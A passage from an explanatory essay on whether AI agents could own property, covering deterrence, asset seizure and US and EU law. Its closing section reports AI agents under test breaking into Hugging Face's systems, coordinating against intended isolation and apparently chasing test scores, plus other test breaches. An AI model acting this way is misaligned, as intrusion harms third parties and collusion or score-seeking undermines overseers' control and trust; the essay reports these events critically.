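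Their other concern is that penalties might not work on an AI. People dread prison because they lose years of their lives and their reputations suffer. Pausing one copy of an AI for ten years might be no loss to it if another copy carried on with its work. Deleting it would be a penalty only if it cared about surviving, or if no other copy could pursue its goals. Fines are more promising because money helps with almost any goal, which is one reason Salib and Goldstein want AIs to own property. But a fine doesn't deter an agent that will hand all its earnings to its maker anyway.

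The state could also take away an agent's permission to trade. Hadfield and Koh suggest licences for agents that work in areas such as law, finance and critical infrastructure, and approved platforms on which others could monitor them. Losing a licence would hurt any AI that needed to buy or sell. Like a boycott, the penalty would depend on other agents refusing to deal with the offender, but they could check a public list of offenders.

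### Who carries out the order

Some assets are much easier to seize than others. If an agent has got its name onto a land title, a court can order the registrar to change the entry without the agent's cooperation. The same goes for registered shares and bank accounts. Companies that issue digital coins backed by dollars can freeze the coins at a given address, and they have done so for police. Bitcoin has no issuer to freeze it. A judge can jail a person who refuses to hand over the key to a bitcoin wallet, but an AI might be impossible to pressure that way. If so, the court would have to find the key on a computer that it could physically reach.

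Courts have a similar problem with ships, whose owners often hide behind foreign companies. A court can have a ship arrested in port and sold to pay certain debts, such as an unpaid fuel bill, without first finding the owner. States could let courts do the same with the data-centre computers that AI agents run on. This would work only while an agent needed that particular computer and had not moved to a country whose courts wouldn't help.

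In all of these cases a third party, such as a registrar, a bank or a data centre manager, has to obey the court. The human owner is safest where people still do those jobs, or can at least override the software that does them. AIs doing those jobs would be in the position of Basu's warden, who enforces the rule in only one of the two equilibria. An AI bailiff might instead be law-following, as O'Keefe and colleagues hope, and carry out the order whatever the other AIs expected. That would protect a weak owner best, but someone would have to build the bailiff well and be able to check that it still worked.

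### What the law allowed in late 2026

No US court had recognised an AI as an owner by late 2026. The closest cases came from the computer scientist Stephen Thaler, who sought intellectual property rights in the output of his AI systems. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), a federal appeals court held that a copyrighted work needs a human author, partly because copyright initially belongs to the author and machines can't own property. The UK Supreme Court ruled in 2023 that an AI could not be named as the inventor on a patent, and that owning the machine did not entitle Thaler to a patent.

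An AI can still make contracts for someone else. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law from 1999 that nearly every US state has adopted, allows "electronic agents" to form a contract even if no human knows its terms. The contract binds the people or companies that use the agents.

Under European law, too, liability falls on a person or a company. The European Parliament had been interested in electronic personality, but said in 2020 that AI systems didn't need it. From 9 December 2026, a revised EU directive treats software as a product, so its maker can be liable if a defect causes injury or damages property. The directive doesn't cover purely financial losses, so the bus driver couldn't use it to recover his rent.

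Some American lawyers think an AI could get most of the benefits of ownership through a company. In *The Implications of Modern Business-Entity Law for the Regulation of Autonomous Systems* (2015), Shawn Bayern described how a founder could set up a limited liability company, put assets into it, and have its operating agreement require it to do whatever a certain program decides. The founder, who is the only member, then resigns. This leaves a company that can own property, make contracts and sue, but is controlled by software and has no members.

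Matthew Scherer disputed this in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2018). Many state laws dissolve a company that has had no members for a set period, often 90 days, and he doubted that judges would let an operating agreement override that rule. Lynn LoPucki's *Algorithmic Entities* (2018) took the possibility more seriously. States compete for company registration fees and generally recognise companies from other states, so one permissive state could be enough. Since 2021 Wyoming has offered a type of company that can leave much of its management to software on a blockchain, though this is not the same as a company without members.

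A simpler arrangement is for a person to remain the owner and promise to follow the AI's instructions. The AI would control the assets in practice while the person kept the promise. If the person took the money, the AI could not sue, so its control would be closer to the stranger's use of the parking space than to a property right. This arrangement would give Assadi's argument little support, because the AI would have no legal title to lose if property law broke down.

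At least three states have ruled out personhood for AIs. Idaho did so in 2022, in a law that also covers animals, natural features and inanimate objects. North Dakota excluded AI from its legal definition of a person in 2023. Utah followed in 2024 with a law that forbids public bodies, including courts, from granting or recognising personhood for AIs or for things like plants, bodies of water and the weather. Ohio's House Bill 469, introduced in 2025, would bar AIs from owning property, holding financial accounts or managing companies, and would make humans responsible for the harm AIs cause.

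Laws like those in Idaho and Utah would block the rights that Salib and Goldstein propose, but they probably don't stop a company from owning property while software makes its decisions. The company is already a legal person, and the laws don't specify how it must make decisions. Ohio's bill would come closer to preventing this arrangement, at least for companies that Ohio could regulate.

### The intrusion at Hugging Face

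The most prominent recent case of AI agents violating someone else's property did not involve AIs owning property. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), OpenAI found on 20 July that its agents had probably been responsible and moved to contain them.

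METR reported in August that about 1,200 agents had been exchanging messages, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Identifying the individual participants therefore took a long investigation, even with OpenAI's help. But nobody needed to divide the blame among the copies, because OpenAI answered for all of them. The company published its findings and, Axios reported, paused part of its training of new models for two weeks. In September Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI.

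The steps were easier here than they would be for many victims. The agents belonged to a well-known company that kept records, had plenty of money and could switch them off. Anthropic also came forward in July, disclosing that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests, according to Anadolu Agency. A victim might never trace an agent that an anonymous user ran on rented computers. An agent that owned its computers, as some advocates of AI rights propose, would also be harder to switch off.

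These incidents don't show how AIs with property would behave. The agents at Hugging Face had no savings to lose and no reason to expect that they would ever own anything, so Assadi's deterrent didn't apply to them. METR concluded that they mainly wanted to find out how the test would score them, so they weren't trying to get rich either. AIs with property might have been more careful, or they might have done the same. About 500 of the agents stayed out of the attack, but we can't count that as evidence of respect for property without knowing why they did.
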